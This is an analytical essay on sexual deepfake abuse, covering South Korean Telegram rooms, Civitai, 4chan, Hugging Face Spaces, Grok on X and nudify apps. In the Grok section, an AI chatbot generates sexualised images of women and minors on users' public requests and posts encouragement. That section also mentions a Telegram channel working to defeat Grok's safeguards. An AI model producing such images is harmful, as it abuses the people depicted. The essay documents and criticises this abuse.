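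In Truthdig's *Inside South Korea's Thriving Digital Sex Abuse Machine* (2026), a reporter who entered some of the rooms undercover says that a newcomer had to give the administrator a photograph of a woman he knew, with her age, occupation and where she lived, and make up a sexual story about her. According to *My body is not your Porn*, applicants to a room apparently used by soldiers had to submit their own service records and prove that they had sent a sexually harassing message to a female soldier whom the administrators had picked. Members called women soldiers "military supplies" and used a "tribute form" to request photographs of them.

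On r/deepfakes and MrDeepFakes, members earned respect by making convincing videos and helping beginners. On Telegram, the bot made that skill unnecessary. A boy who could not have installed a face-swap program could still offer a classmate's picture and identifying details, which no expert had. Geek masculinity therefore explains little about these rooms. They fit the definition of a toxic technoculture only loosely, because members relied on the technology without showing much interest in it.

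The entry test also made every member an accomplice. *My body is not your Porn* compares it to the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a bigger one. The test may well have had this effect, but it also kept out anyone unwilling to betray a woman he knew, so the members would have been unusually callous even if the rooms had changed nobody.

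Members of the peer humiliation rooms also often intended to harm the women, whereas members of MrDeepFakes argued that the videos did no harm. Members of the rooms used a woman's details to harass her by phone and on social media, and if she sent an explicit video under pressure, they used it to threaten her. In chat logs that the Truthdig reporter read, someone wrote that what excited him most about a teenage girl's video was knowing that it had destroyed her life.

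This kind of humiliation depends on an audience that knows the victim. An 18-year-old who had received thousands of reports from victims told AFP, in a story carried by Gulf News, that the spread of the videos among acquaintances was "even more humiliating and painful" than the deepfake itself. Victims often can't tell which acquaintance is responsible. One woman interviewed by CNN (2025) could not identify the person who sent her the images, though the sender seemed to know her personal details.

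Some of the boys were probably more thoughtless than cruel. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told a forum in August 2026 that many young suspects had treated the images as entertainment to share with friends. Jung (2026), in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, also quotes him saying that suspects often claim they did not know it was a serious offence. Suspects have an obvious reason to say this, but the attitude they describe resembles the disregard that earlier deepfake makers showed when they had nothing to fear.

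### Whom the police caught

From January to October 2024, police arrested 506 people for deepfake sex crimes. Asia Economy's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year* reports that 411 of them were teenagers, including 78 too young for criminal punishment. Only five were 40 or older. Moon (2025), in *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*, and Kim (2026), in the Herald Business, give the teenagers' share for the next two years.

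| Period | Deepfake cases | Teenagers among deepfake suspects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to October 2024 | no comparable figure | 81% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 | nearly 62% |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | 1,168 | 59% |

These percentages cover only the people police caught. A boy who makes images of girls at his own school may be easier to trace than an adult with an anonymous account, so teenagers could make up a smaller share of all offenders than of those caught.

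Figures for victims' ages cover all digital sex crimes, including hidden filming and blackmail, rather than deepfakes alone. Jung (2026), in *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*, reports 3,052 victims aged 19 or younger in 2025, the first total above 3,000 since a national response centre began collecting the data in 2018. Journalists and activists who watched the rooms said the deepfake victims were overwhelmingly women and teenage girls, according to OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024).

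The offenders in the newest cases range from schoolboys to a police officer. In July 2026, police referred eight boys from one middle school for making and sharing deepfakes of ten girls there. Four of the boys were under 14, so they went to a juvenile court instead of to prosecutors (Seoul Shinmun, 2026). Two months later, police arrested an officer who had allegedly made more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew over more than two years while serving at a Seoul police station (Jung, 2026, *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*).

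### Protest, new laws and a fall in cases

In September 2024, some 6,000 women gathered in Seoul, chanting "Punish creators, distributors, and viewers alike". Many of their complaints were about the police and courts. In the Seoul National University case, police and prosecutors had declined to pursue the suspects until the victims, their lawyers and an activist got the case reopened. According to Truthdig, the main perpetrator received a ten-year prison sentence that October.

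South Korea banned making and distributing sexual deepfakes in 2020, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that few people had been punished. In September 2024 parliament also made it a crime to possess, buy, store or watch them. Possession is illegal even without intent to distribute. Daum's *Gov't, public and parents on alert as deepfake sex crimes rise* reported that the government and the ruling party had agreed to raise the maximum sentence for making and distributing deepfakes to seven years. Longer sentences matter little to offenders under 14, though, and speakers at the 2026 forum wanted better education for them.

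Foreign companies became only somewhat more cooperative. Telegram removed 25 deepfakes at the media regulator's request in September 2024. But police later told the forum that foreign messaging services and platforms had answered 58% of their 26,697 requests for data, according to Jung's report.

Kim reports 1,176 deepfake cases between January and October 2026, 26% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The police totals don't match exactly, since this ten-month figure is slightly higher than the one for the twelve months from November 2025, but both sets of figures show a decline of about a quarter. Police attribute the decline to tougher penalties and the wider government response. It is probably real, because police also opened more than three times as many undercover investigations as the year before, which would normally uncover more cases. But members may also have become better at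 hiding.

Police recorded 4,411 cases of digital sex crime overall, almost the same as the year before. Truthdig argues that the crisis has become worse, citing a site for secretly filmed images of wives and girlfriends that had 60% more daily users in 2025 than when the new law passed. Deepfakes may have declined while other kinds of abuse increased, or while police got better at finding those other kinds.

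### Four eras of the same abuse

*My body is not your Porn* aims to explain why this abuse keeps returning. Its six researchers reviewed 47 academic papers, 59 news articles and the amendment histories of four laws, and met weekly from October 2024 to May 2025 to compare the cases. They call the result a genealogy, a history that traces how people revive old practices and combine them in new ways. All six are South Korean women, and they say their experience of misogyny in the country informed their interpretation.

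The first era began in the late 1990s, when people copied videotapes of sexual abuse and asked for them on early computer networks. In one notorious case, high-school boys had filmed themselves assaulting a younger girl, and a court put the girl on probation for producing obscene material.

In the next era, the abuse centered on hidden cameras. The site Soranet, which closed in 2016 after 17 years, hosted secretly filmed pictures of women. To participate fully, a man had to become a "creator" by submitting such pictures, and he rose in rank by submitting more extreme ones. File-storage companies made money from similar material, and some also secretly owned the services that victims paid to remove it.

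In the late 2010s, operators of the "Nth rooms" on Telegram blackmailed women and girls into making sexual videos. The operators used free rooms to advertise the paid ones, and members collected points and ranks. The deepfake rooms form the fourth era.

The deepfake rooms kept several practices from earlier communities. Soranet had required members to contribute pictures, and the humiliation rooms required newcomers to hand over a photograph and personal details. The Nth rooms had offered free samples, and the bots offered free images. In every era, men looked at the pictures together and judged the women. The main change was that offenders no longer needed to film a woman or contact her. The study emphasises that a victim may therefore have no chance to notice the abuse, let alone refuse.

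It is less certain how these practices were passed on. Later operators of the Nth rooms are known to have taken over the first operator's methods, but the study gives more evidence of similarities between the Nth rooms and the deepfake rooms than of a direct link. Any closed group that trades in illegal material has reasons to test newcomers and give away samples, so the organisers of the deepfake rooms could have arrived at both practices independently. The researchers also worked mostly from famous cases, which tend to make events look more continuous. Truthdig says that men from the Nth rooms came back as producers of deepfakes, but gives no figures.

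In 2021 the press reported on a middle-school student who had paid someone online for a sexual deepfake of two 15-year-old girls. He then learned the technique, made 177 such images, some of them of children, and sold them in Telegram rooms. The study uses the case to show how easy-to-use tools turn consumers into producers.

The case also seems to involve both selection and influence. The student wanted the first image before he could make one, so the Telegram market didn't create that desire. But through the market he learned that strangers would pay for such images, and he found a place to sell his own. Without those buyers he might still have made some deepfakes, but probably not 177. Nobody has established how often this happens, and one case isn't enough to estimate it.

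### Old misogyny, new rooms

Burkell and Gosse (2019) give the wider-society explanation in their article "Nothing new here". According to Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, they argue that focusing narrowly on each victim's injury can obscure the general tolerance of misogyny that makes deepfakes effective attacks. Even when people know an image is fake, it can do damage, because they still attach shame to a woman who appears in a sexual image.

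Mahr builds on this to explain the deepfakes in terms of power. People have used pictures to shame women since long before computers, from medieval paintings to schoolyard collages and revenge pornography. Mahr calls the deepfake version "visual coercion", because the maker forces a woman to appear in a scene he has chosen. Mahr also argues that a woman's fame and the number of available pictures of her make her easier to target but don't explain why men feel entitled to make deepfakes of her.

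Mahr's article is a theoretical essay with no new data, but South Korea provides some of the evidence it lacks. Men there used four successive technologies against the same kind of target, and the authorities repeatedly treated the abuse as minor or blamed the victim. If new tools were the whole cause, the abuse in earlier eras should have been much less like the abuse today.

A case from 2026 also suggests that demand existed well beyond the rooms. Kim reports that from 2023 to February 2026, a man in his twenties advertised on social media that he would make deepfakes from pictures of people's acquaintances. Police arrested 112 of his customers, all men. As far as the report indicates, the customers just answered an advertisement, with no entry test to pass and no audience to admire them.

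However, misogyny alone does not explain well who did this or when. *My body is not your Porn* cites a 2019 finding that 78.9% of South Korean men in their twenties thought feminism was about female supremacy. Even if that belief reflects hostility to women, most of the men who held it presumably never made a deepfake. Men over 40 grew up in a society at least as patriarchal, yet they were 1% of the suspects in 2024. Deepfake cases also fell by a quarter between 2025 and 2026, although sexism did not disappear.

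Even if the attitudes were widespread, the abuse may appear to have clustered in particular rooms partly because rooms are easier to discover. Reporters and activists could join a room and count its members, but they could not see someone using a bot alone. Only investigations revealed the police officer and the seller's 112 customers, and there may be many others like them. The long lists of schools also suggest that the abuse was spread across the country and that people used the rooms to organise it.

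But the rooms, unlike a general attitude, also brought together people who knew the same girl, or at least her school, and so created the audience that humiliation requires. They gave boys a reason to collect details that a bot didn't need. Because every member had broken the law or come close to it, each could feel fairly sure that the others would keep quiet. Telegram made this easier, since organisers could open and close rooms at will and police struggled to get information about users.

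The rooms probably account for a larger share of the harassment than of the images. Without a room, a boy could still have used the bot to make a deepfake from a classmate's photograph, but he would have been less likely to publish her address with it or to find strangers willing to phone her.

This history also makes it harder to treat the online community and the wider society as competing causes. Users of Soranet developed insulting names for South Korean women, and some such names became common in mainstream media. A teenager who joined a Telegram room in 2024 may have learned contempt for women from the wider society, where earlier online communities had helped to spread it.

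## Civitai and 4chan: sharing models of real people, 2022 to 2026

The Telegram bots in South Korea did all the technical work for their users. People who wanted more control over the pictures could use Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in 2022 and that anyone could download, modify and run without supervision. Users began making adapters for it, thousands of which reproduced a real person's likeness.

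Adapters changed what members of a deepfake community could share with one another. On MrDeepFakes, a shared video gave viewers only that video, and a shared faceset still took other makers a lot of work to use. Anyone who downloads an adapter can make as many new pictures as they like of the person it depicts, including in scenes the adapter's maker did not plan. One member does the skilled work of making the adapter, and thousands of others can use it without learning how to make one.

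A company built the image generator, but hobbyists trained it to depict particular women. Because community members now supplied an important part of the tool, it is harder to separate the community's share of the harm from the tool's.

### The likenesses on Civitai

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, opened in November 2022 and became the main public repository for models of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models there that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. About 80% of the models were adapters. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups.

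Some of these "celebrities" were barely known. More than 1,000 of the models had tags that referred to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Even MrDeepFakes had nominally required 100,000 followers. Of the 2,804 uploaders, half had posted a single model, and one had posted 975.

These figures measure how easily people could make fake images, not how many they made or how many were sexual. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and nobody can see what people do with a model after downloading it. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". The share tagged "nude" may be low because Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly ban models that could produce them. An uploader could stay within the rules by advertising such a model with modest sample pictures.

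Hawkins and colleagues also compared Civitai with Hugging Face, a much larger site for AI models of all kinds that prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented. Among models based on Stable Diffusion, 11% on Civitai and 0.3% on Hugging Face were likenesses of real people. Among models based on a newer generator, released in August 2024, the shares were 35% and 14.5%. Openly sexual models made up between 3% and 6% of each group on both sites, so the large difference between the sites was specific to likenesses.

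People on both sites were adapting the same generators, so the gap seems to come from the sites rather than the software, but the comparison is rough. Hawkins and colleagues counted only adapters on Civitai but included other kinds of model on Hugging Face, which probably widened the gap. Uploaders with celebrity adapters would also naturally choose the site where people were looking for them.

### What Civitai rewarded

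*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025; published in *Big Data & Society* in 2026) is the largest study of the site, covering 40.6 million images and 231,252 models. Civitai rated 41% of new images as not suitable for all ages in January 2023, and 80% in December 2024. That category is much wider than pornography. Civitai's chief executive had argued that less than 20% of the site's content was rated PG-13 or above, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

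Wagner and Cetinic found that 33,804 adapters, about 15% of the total, imitated identifiable people. Much of the rest did not involve real people, and creators tagged nearly a third of all models "anime". Civitai as a whole was therefore not a community for making deepfakes, unlike MrDeepFakes.

Civitai encouraged the people who made models of real people. It ran a "celebrity-creator leaderboard" that publicly ranked them, and it let users tip creators in a site currency bought with real money. Users could also post "bounties", which offered this currency for the best model of a person they named. According to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*, almost all the people named were women, and at least one was a private person with no significant presence online.

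Few makers can have shared celebrity models for the tips, since all the models together had earned about $1,500, or roughly four cents each. Bounties may have paid better, but recognition was probably a stronger incentive for most makers, as it had been on r/deepfakes. On Civitai, though, recognition came from the company as well as from other members. Through a leaderboard for celebrity likenesses, makers gained recognition partly for choosing real people as their subjects.

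Wagner and Cetinic argue that rewards like these helped normalize exploitative content in a self-reinforcing cycle. The pattern fits their argument, but they did not compare uploads before and after the leaderboard appeared. Other image generators blocked many sexual requests, so people who wanted such pictures may have gathered on Civitai as it became better known. That would also have raised the share from 41% to 80%, even if existing users had not changed their behavior.

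Wagner and Cetinic's better evidence of a community's influence comes from the software used to label pictures. Makers of adapters often use a program to label their pictures, and the most common programs use a vocabulary taken from an anime picture board, which has many sexual terms and few for subjects such as nature. Wagner and Cetinic found traces of this vocabulary in 42.6% of the models of real people that they could check. A maker with no sexual purpose could therefore bring that community's way of describing women into a model of a real person.

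They also prompted the ten most popular full models on Civitai with just the word "woman" and then just the word "man". The women in the images were mostly nude, and the men often wore professional clothes. The original Stable Diffusion models showed a milder version of the same bias, so the hobbyists' changes seem to have made it worse, though this was a small test using one-word prompts.

### The ban of May 2025

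Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), posted on 22 May, announced that the site would remove every model and image of a real person. The ban covered non-sexual pictures as well as sexual ones, and even fan art of a film character if the actor was recognisable. Civitai described the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which the US president had signed that week.

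Pressure from payment companies was probably the more urgent reason. Civitai had lost its card processor and would stop taking card payments on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The American law made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, but it gave websites another year to set up a removal process and did not require Civitai to delete harmless pictures within days. Another model-sharing site soon restricted celebrity models too and gave the same reason, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

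Nothing in the announcement suggests that the community had changed its mind. Civitai mentioned non-consensual imagery as a concern of legislators, and in effect apologised to its creators and users, who it expected would find the ban frustrating. It also hoped to allow likenesses again one day, with proof of consent. When an earlier filter limited adult content, one user objected that such content "made Civitai unique". In a later post, after a mainstream card service had accepted the site, Civitai called its moderation "a competitive advantage, not just a cost center".

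Civitai still deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, but it could not delete the copies that users had already downloaded. Some members organised an archiving project, and people re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had a stricter written policy than Civitai all along, but the site may have held so few likenesses in 2024 mainly because makers had a better place to put them.

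### Makers, teachers and requesters on 4chan

For *It Takes a Forum*, researchers at the University of Florida and Georgetown University collected 282,154 posts from one continuing discussion on 4chan where participants made and shared sexual deepfakes. They also collected 78,308 posts and comments from six subreddits about AI-generated adult images. Both sets cover 9 June to 21 November 2025. The researchers looked only at the text, not the pictures. They coded 400 of the 4chan posts by hand, then used software to label the rest.

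| Role | What people in this role did | Posts on 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Socialisers | Chatted, reacted and reposted | more than 230,000 |
| Makers | Shared images or answered requests for them | 80,856 |
| Veterans | Discussed the group's history, or posted under a name | 22,568 |
| Requesters | Asked for images, tools or advice | 9,780 |
| Educators | Shared tools and guides, and answered questions | 3,659 |

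A sixth role, the promoter of commercial nudify apps, was important mainly on Reddit. One post could have several roles. The software's labels are imperfect. For example, it found 17,702 posts that requested an image but assigned the requester role to only 9,780 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85 for recognising roles and 0.68 for recognising actions such as requesting or praising.

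Mentions of tools and other resources rose briefly in July and August. The researchers suggest people may have been moving their sharing from Civitai to 4chan, and one member complained that the ban had forced people to make new celebrity adapters privately. But the data begin 18 days after the ban, so there is no pre-ban level to compare with.

Only 62 of the 17,702 requests for images on 4chan (0.4%) received a reply that fulfilled them. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because a maker could post the image without replying to the request, or send it through a private group. Paid requests on MrDeepFakes, by contrast, had nearly always received at least a reply. Members of the 4chan community shared images in 111,470 posts, but they seem to have made what they liked, so a newcomer who wanted pictures of a particular woman had good reason to learn to make them.

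Help with learning was easier to find. Members posted links to the same guides each time they started a new thread. Through those guides, the researchers found 156 adapters depicting 141 famous women and no men. About 75% of requests for resources were for tools that let people make images themselves. Most named targets were celebrities, but 190 posts asked for images of someone the poster knew. One member claimed to have used the guides to make an adapter of every girl he knew.

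Members knew about the new American law but often dismissed it. One noted that nobody seemed to have been arrested. Some long-time members moved images they considered too extreme into encrypted private groups, which they believed the law did not cover.

### Did teaching turn members into makers?

The best evidence for the community explanation comes from 391 users who posted under a name. Of these, 172 shared images, and 71 of those had first appeared in another role, usually by joining in the conversation. Forty of the 71 (56.3%) had interacted with an educator before sharing their first image. In the researchers' example, a user asked for advice on training a model, thanked the person who sent a guide, and later posted a first image.

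The study does not show whether the educators turned these people into makers. It does not report how many of the 219 named users who never shared an image had also dealt with an educator. If that share was also about 56%, users who had dealt with an educator were no more likely to become makers than those who had not.

Even a large difference between the groups would not prove that meeting an educator leads users to share images. The user in the example had decided to train a model before asking for help, so the wish to make images came before the lesson. People who post a lot are also more likely both to meet an educator and to share an image, even if neither causes the other. A fair comparison would be between equally active users who had asked similar questions, some of whom got an answer and some of whom did not.

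More than 95% of the posts were anonymous, which is a further problem because nobody can follow most members from one post to the next. The few who chose a name may have cared more about their reputation than other members. Some could also have shared images anonymously before they took a name, in which case they were not new makers.

The researchers say that 56.3% may be an underestimate, because people who were already makers when the data began do not count as having changed roles. The count does miss some earlier changes, but those people are absent from both the 40 and the 71, so including them could raise or lower the percentage.

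The educators probably increased what some members could do, since people asked them specific technical questions and got usable answers. It is much less clear whether they made anyone want to create sexual deepfakes. Some of the guides later went offline, and studying whether fewer people shared a first image while a guide was missing would test the educators' influence better than counting who had spoken to whom.

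### Pride in craft, or a liking for free tools?

Members of the 4chan group responded better to adapters than to commercial nudify apps. Of the reactions to shared adapters, 89.7% were positive, so at most 10.3% were negative, compared with 30% of the reactions to links for the apps.

Posts that shared tools were also more likely to get a response (66.4%) than posts that shared images (57.4%) or requested them (41.6%). Among named users, the ten who got the most responses taught more than the others, although teaching made up less than 4% of their posts.

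4chan has no karma, and most of its members post anonymously and so can't build a reputation. Yet people kept sharing files for free, with little reward beyond a few approving replies from strangers. This praise may have guided newcomers much as upvotes do on Reddit. Users praised the file and its maker without involving the woman it depicted.

One reading is that members were proud of their craft. An adapter takes some effort and gives its user a lot of control, while an app does the work for anyone who pays. Sellers on MrDeepFakes had similarly looked down on "cheapfakes". The concept of geek masculinity would also predict contempt for people who buy what others can build.

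But adapters were also free. Someone who posted a link to an app might be earning credits from it, so members could have objected to the price or the advertising without caring about skill. Commercial apps came up in only 284 posts, so the 30% is based on few reactions. Members also mentioned Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, slightly more often than Stable Diffusion. Using Grok takes hardly any skill, so a group that cared mainly about craft should have mentioned it less, unless most of the mentions were insults.

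On balance, a preference for tools that were free and easy to control explains the figures at least as well as pride does. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by looking at how members reacted to free tools that took no effort to use. Members would have scorned such tools if they were motivated by pride, and welcomed them if they just wanted free pictures.

### Referral links on Reddit

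In the six subreddits, by contrast, users often promoted nudify apps through referral links. The researchers searched for the names of 54 apps and found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned at least one. Two-thirds included a referral link, which typically earned the poster free credits when someone else signed up or paid. One post advertising an undressing bot attracted more than 380 replies with further links. The word "consent" appeared in only one of the 3,683 posts and comments.

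Few of these promoters look like members of a community. On average, they posted referral links only 2.4 times each, and the ten busiest received almost no replies. In October 2025 the company behind the most-mentioned app changed its terms so that it could cancel users' rewards. Mentions of the app fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users switched to other apps. The timing suggests that many had been advertising more for the credits than out of any shared belief.

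### Undressing tools on Hugging Face

By 2026 people could also use open models without downloading anything. Hugging Face hosts "Spaces", web pages where anyone can try a model, usually for free. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a July report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined how easily people could use these pages to make sexual deepfakes.

Bouchaud and Semenzin first had a language model read the code of nearly 500 popular Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the results, and none checked what users had typed or uploaded. They then tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces on an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman. Seven of the nine undressed her in response to a plain request. Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and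 OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces to find out what people wanted from these tools. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They received 1,081 different requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. Women were the targets in 95% of those cases. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

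The figure of 73% may not be a minimum, although Bouchaud and Semenzin consider it one because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. People refused by other services may have been trying one unfamiliar Space after another, while someone who wanted to remove a background could have used almost any photo editor. The study also counted requests, not people, so a few users could have sent many of them. The result is alarming for Hugging Face, but it does not show that most people who edit pictures with AI want to undress someone.

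Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person. The rest showed apparently ordinary people, although some of the pictures may have been AI-generated. This is almost the reverse of Civitai and MrDeepFakes, where most of the people shown were celebrities. Makers who want an audience need a face others will recognise, but someone working alone in a Space can upload a picture of anyone.

Hugging Face did have something of a community around these tools. Some users posted comparisons of undressing services by price and by how well they preserved a person's face. Bouchaud and Semenzin liken these posts to a shopping guide. But there is no evidence that the people who sent the 1,081 requests had read the posts.

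Hugging Face's reply appeared in WIRED, and Senator Margaret Hassan repeated its main points in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem, but that filtering every prompt or scanning every result across the platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked it to explain the technical obstacles and disclose how many tools it had removed. In France, the High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission, a police reporting service and the media regulator, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

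Even if Hugging Face is right about scanning everything, it could test the tools themselves. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can undress someone. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, explain that such a test must check whether the result still shows the person in the original photograph, since nudity alone may be consensual. A prototype does not prove the method would work on all 1.5 million Spaces, but the company could start with the few that most people use.

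## Grok on X and nudify apps: abuse without a specialist community

In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began replying to women's photographs by asking its chatbot, Grok, to put the women in bikinis or take off their clothes. Grok posted the results publicly in the same thread. Users didn't have to train an adapter, join a forum or follow a guide. This challenges the idea that communities cause sexual deepfakes, because what may be the largest wave of them so far came from people who mostly had little in common except an account on X.

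Making a sexual deepfake used to take four steps, according to Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. A person had to find a tool, get a picture of the target, make the fake in private and then post it. On X, a person could do all four with one public reply, since the audience was already on the site and the photograph often was too.

xAI, the company that makes Grok, had been warned that its tools could be used for sexual abuse. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that Grok would edit photos to remove women's clothes, publicly on X. Later that year, the charity RAINN said that the "spicy" setting of Grok's video generator would lead to sexual abuse. xAI still released the image-editing feature in December, and the wave of abuse followed within weeks.

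### How many images, and for how long

The highest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that examined a random sample of Grok's images and scaled up the result. According to the magazine shado, about 65% of the images were sexualised, or roughly 190 a minute. Over 11 days that is about 3 million, including some 23,000 of children. The magazine describes this as 3 million people, but the group counted images, and one woman could appear in many of them.

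Other counts covered shorter periods and found lower rates. The Guardian counted 6,000 an hour over one day, and Ding and colleagues cite a Bloomberg figure of more than 6,700. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted 7,751 in one hour on 8 January, which *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) treats as the peak. The campaign group's average works out to about 11,400 an hour, well above that peak, so the group must have used a wider definition or found posts that the others missed. Even the lowest rate, sustained for 11 days, would produce about 1.6 million images.

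X was slow to act. On 7 January, *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still producing sexualised images of prominent women and of minors. Two days later, X let only paying subscribers request images from the Grok account, but as Ding and colleagues point out, people could still use the same model for free on Grok's website and in its app. On 14 January, X announced technical restrictions meant to stop users from using Grok to depict real people in revealing clothing. NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

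The restrictions did not end the abuse. From 19 February to 27 March, Fontana and colleagues visited the public page of Grok's replies at random times and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of them, and the pictures were still available in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as possible sexual deepfakes. One of the researchers checked each one and confirmed that in 1,526 cases a user had asked for such an image and received it. In 57 of those cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. With or without these 57, the confirmed cases made up about 3% of the conversations with available images.

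Abuse probably did decline between the earlier study, which found 65%, and this one, which found 3%. The two studies used different definitions, but that alone is unlikely to account for so large a difference. Fontana and colleagues do not say whether abuse had fallen, because they have no figures of their own from before January. Some of the missing pictures may have disappeared because they were abusive, but even if all of them were, the share would still be under 6%. The paywall, the technical restrictions and fading novelty could all have contributed to the decline.

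### Did X's users form a community?

X's users as a whole are too numerous and varied to be a toxic technoculture. There is little sign that the people who asked Grok for sexual deepfakes formed one within the site. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 users, about 4% of those who had asked Grok for any image. Four in five of the 839 appeared only once, while nine people accounted for a fifth of the cases. The sample caught only part of Grok's activity, so some who appeared once had probably made other requests.

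A small number of people also supplied most of the videos on MrDeepFakes, but they had a forum where they could learn from one another and earn a reputation. Heavy users of Grok didn't need to do either, and by February the main requirement was a paid subscription.

Public prompting did, however, teach users some of what a forum would, because each request showed onlookers what to type and what they would get. Rajadesingan and colleagues found that newcomers to political subreddits had mostly learned the local standards before their first post, and X's users could learn in the same way without joining anything.

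Imitation would explain why the practice spread so quickly, but so would everyone getting the editing feature at about the same time, or press coverage once the wave had begun. X's records could help to separate these causes. If people who had seen such a request were more likely to make one than similar people who had not, that would be good evidence of imitation.

Many users seem to have thought of the requests as a joke. About 19% of the targets in Fontana and colleagues' data were men, compared with under 5% of the people identified on MrDeepFakes, and those named most often included Donald Trump, several other political leaders and Musk. Someone who asks for a picture of a president in a ridiculous costume is probably joking. Once such pictures are common, users can more easily pass off the same request about an unknown woman as a joke too.

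The women targeted could find the joke hard to distinguish from an attack. Users often posted the fakes beneath a woman's own post, where she and her followers would see them. This gave them an audience that already knew her, which members of the South Korean humiliation rooms had to create by collecting a woman's details. The magazine shado reports that users targeted female politicians, a woman who had publicly criticised Musk, and another who had died hours earlier. It attributes some of these images to incel communities, groups of men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. It gives no figures, but if it is right, some users had already learned their hostility elsewhere and needed only a tool to make the images.

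Approval also seemed to come from the people in charge. On 3 January a post on Grok's account read "Loving the bikini image requests – keeping it fun!" The chatbot may have produced this without anyone at xAI approving it, but users could easily have taken it as encouragement. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a March report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If the suspicion proves correct, X's owner encouraged the abuse as upvotes had on r/deepfakes, but for a far larger audience.

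At least one specialist group did form around Grok. According to Ding and colleagues, thousands of users in a Telegram channel worked on defeating Grok's safeguards.

### Nudify apps: customers instead of members

Nudify apps had been selling this service for years before Grok offered it in public. Cassidy Gibson and colleagues (2025) examined how 20 popular nudify websites presented themselves, what they offered and how they made money. Many were designed for pictures of women, and they could place the person in sexual positions as well as undress her. Payment methods included credit cards and cryptocurrency.

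Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that new customers get their first few images free and need only an email address and an ordinary portrait. The Telegram bots in South Korea also attracted users with free images.

The news site Indicator estimated that the nudify business was worth about $36 million a year, which is small for an industry with so many visitors. The sites rely on much larger companies. Of the 85 that Indicator audited, 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account.

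These businesses find customers through advertising. The research firm Graphika counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in September 2023. Referral links on sites such as Reddit and X helped bring them in, and the number of these links grew more than twentyfold that year. In another audit, every search for nudify tools on Google, Yahoo and Bing led to at least one such app within the first 20 results.

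Some sites use the names of potential victims to advertise. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudify app beside a politician's biography, social media accounts or official portrait. Eight members, all women, appeared in fake sexual images that were still online. The brief's headline finding, that deepfake pornography affects one in six women members, is based on gateway pages and old search results as well as actual images.

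A gateway page can create demand as well as meet it, because someone who looks up a politician out of curiosity sees an offer to make a fake nude of her. On r/deepfakes, by contrast, people had to find the forum before its members could make such images seem ordinary to them.

Nudify apps also reach customers through app stores. In November 2026, an investigation by WIRED and AI Forensics found that one operator ran more than 400 connected apps and domains that appeared to offer things like pet portraits, language lessons and fitness advice (Patel, 2026, *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*). When someone installed one of the apps, a remote server controlled whether it showed the advertised features or a hidden generator of sexual images. The store's reviewers could therefore see a harmless app while some customers saw the generator.

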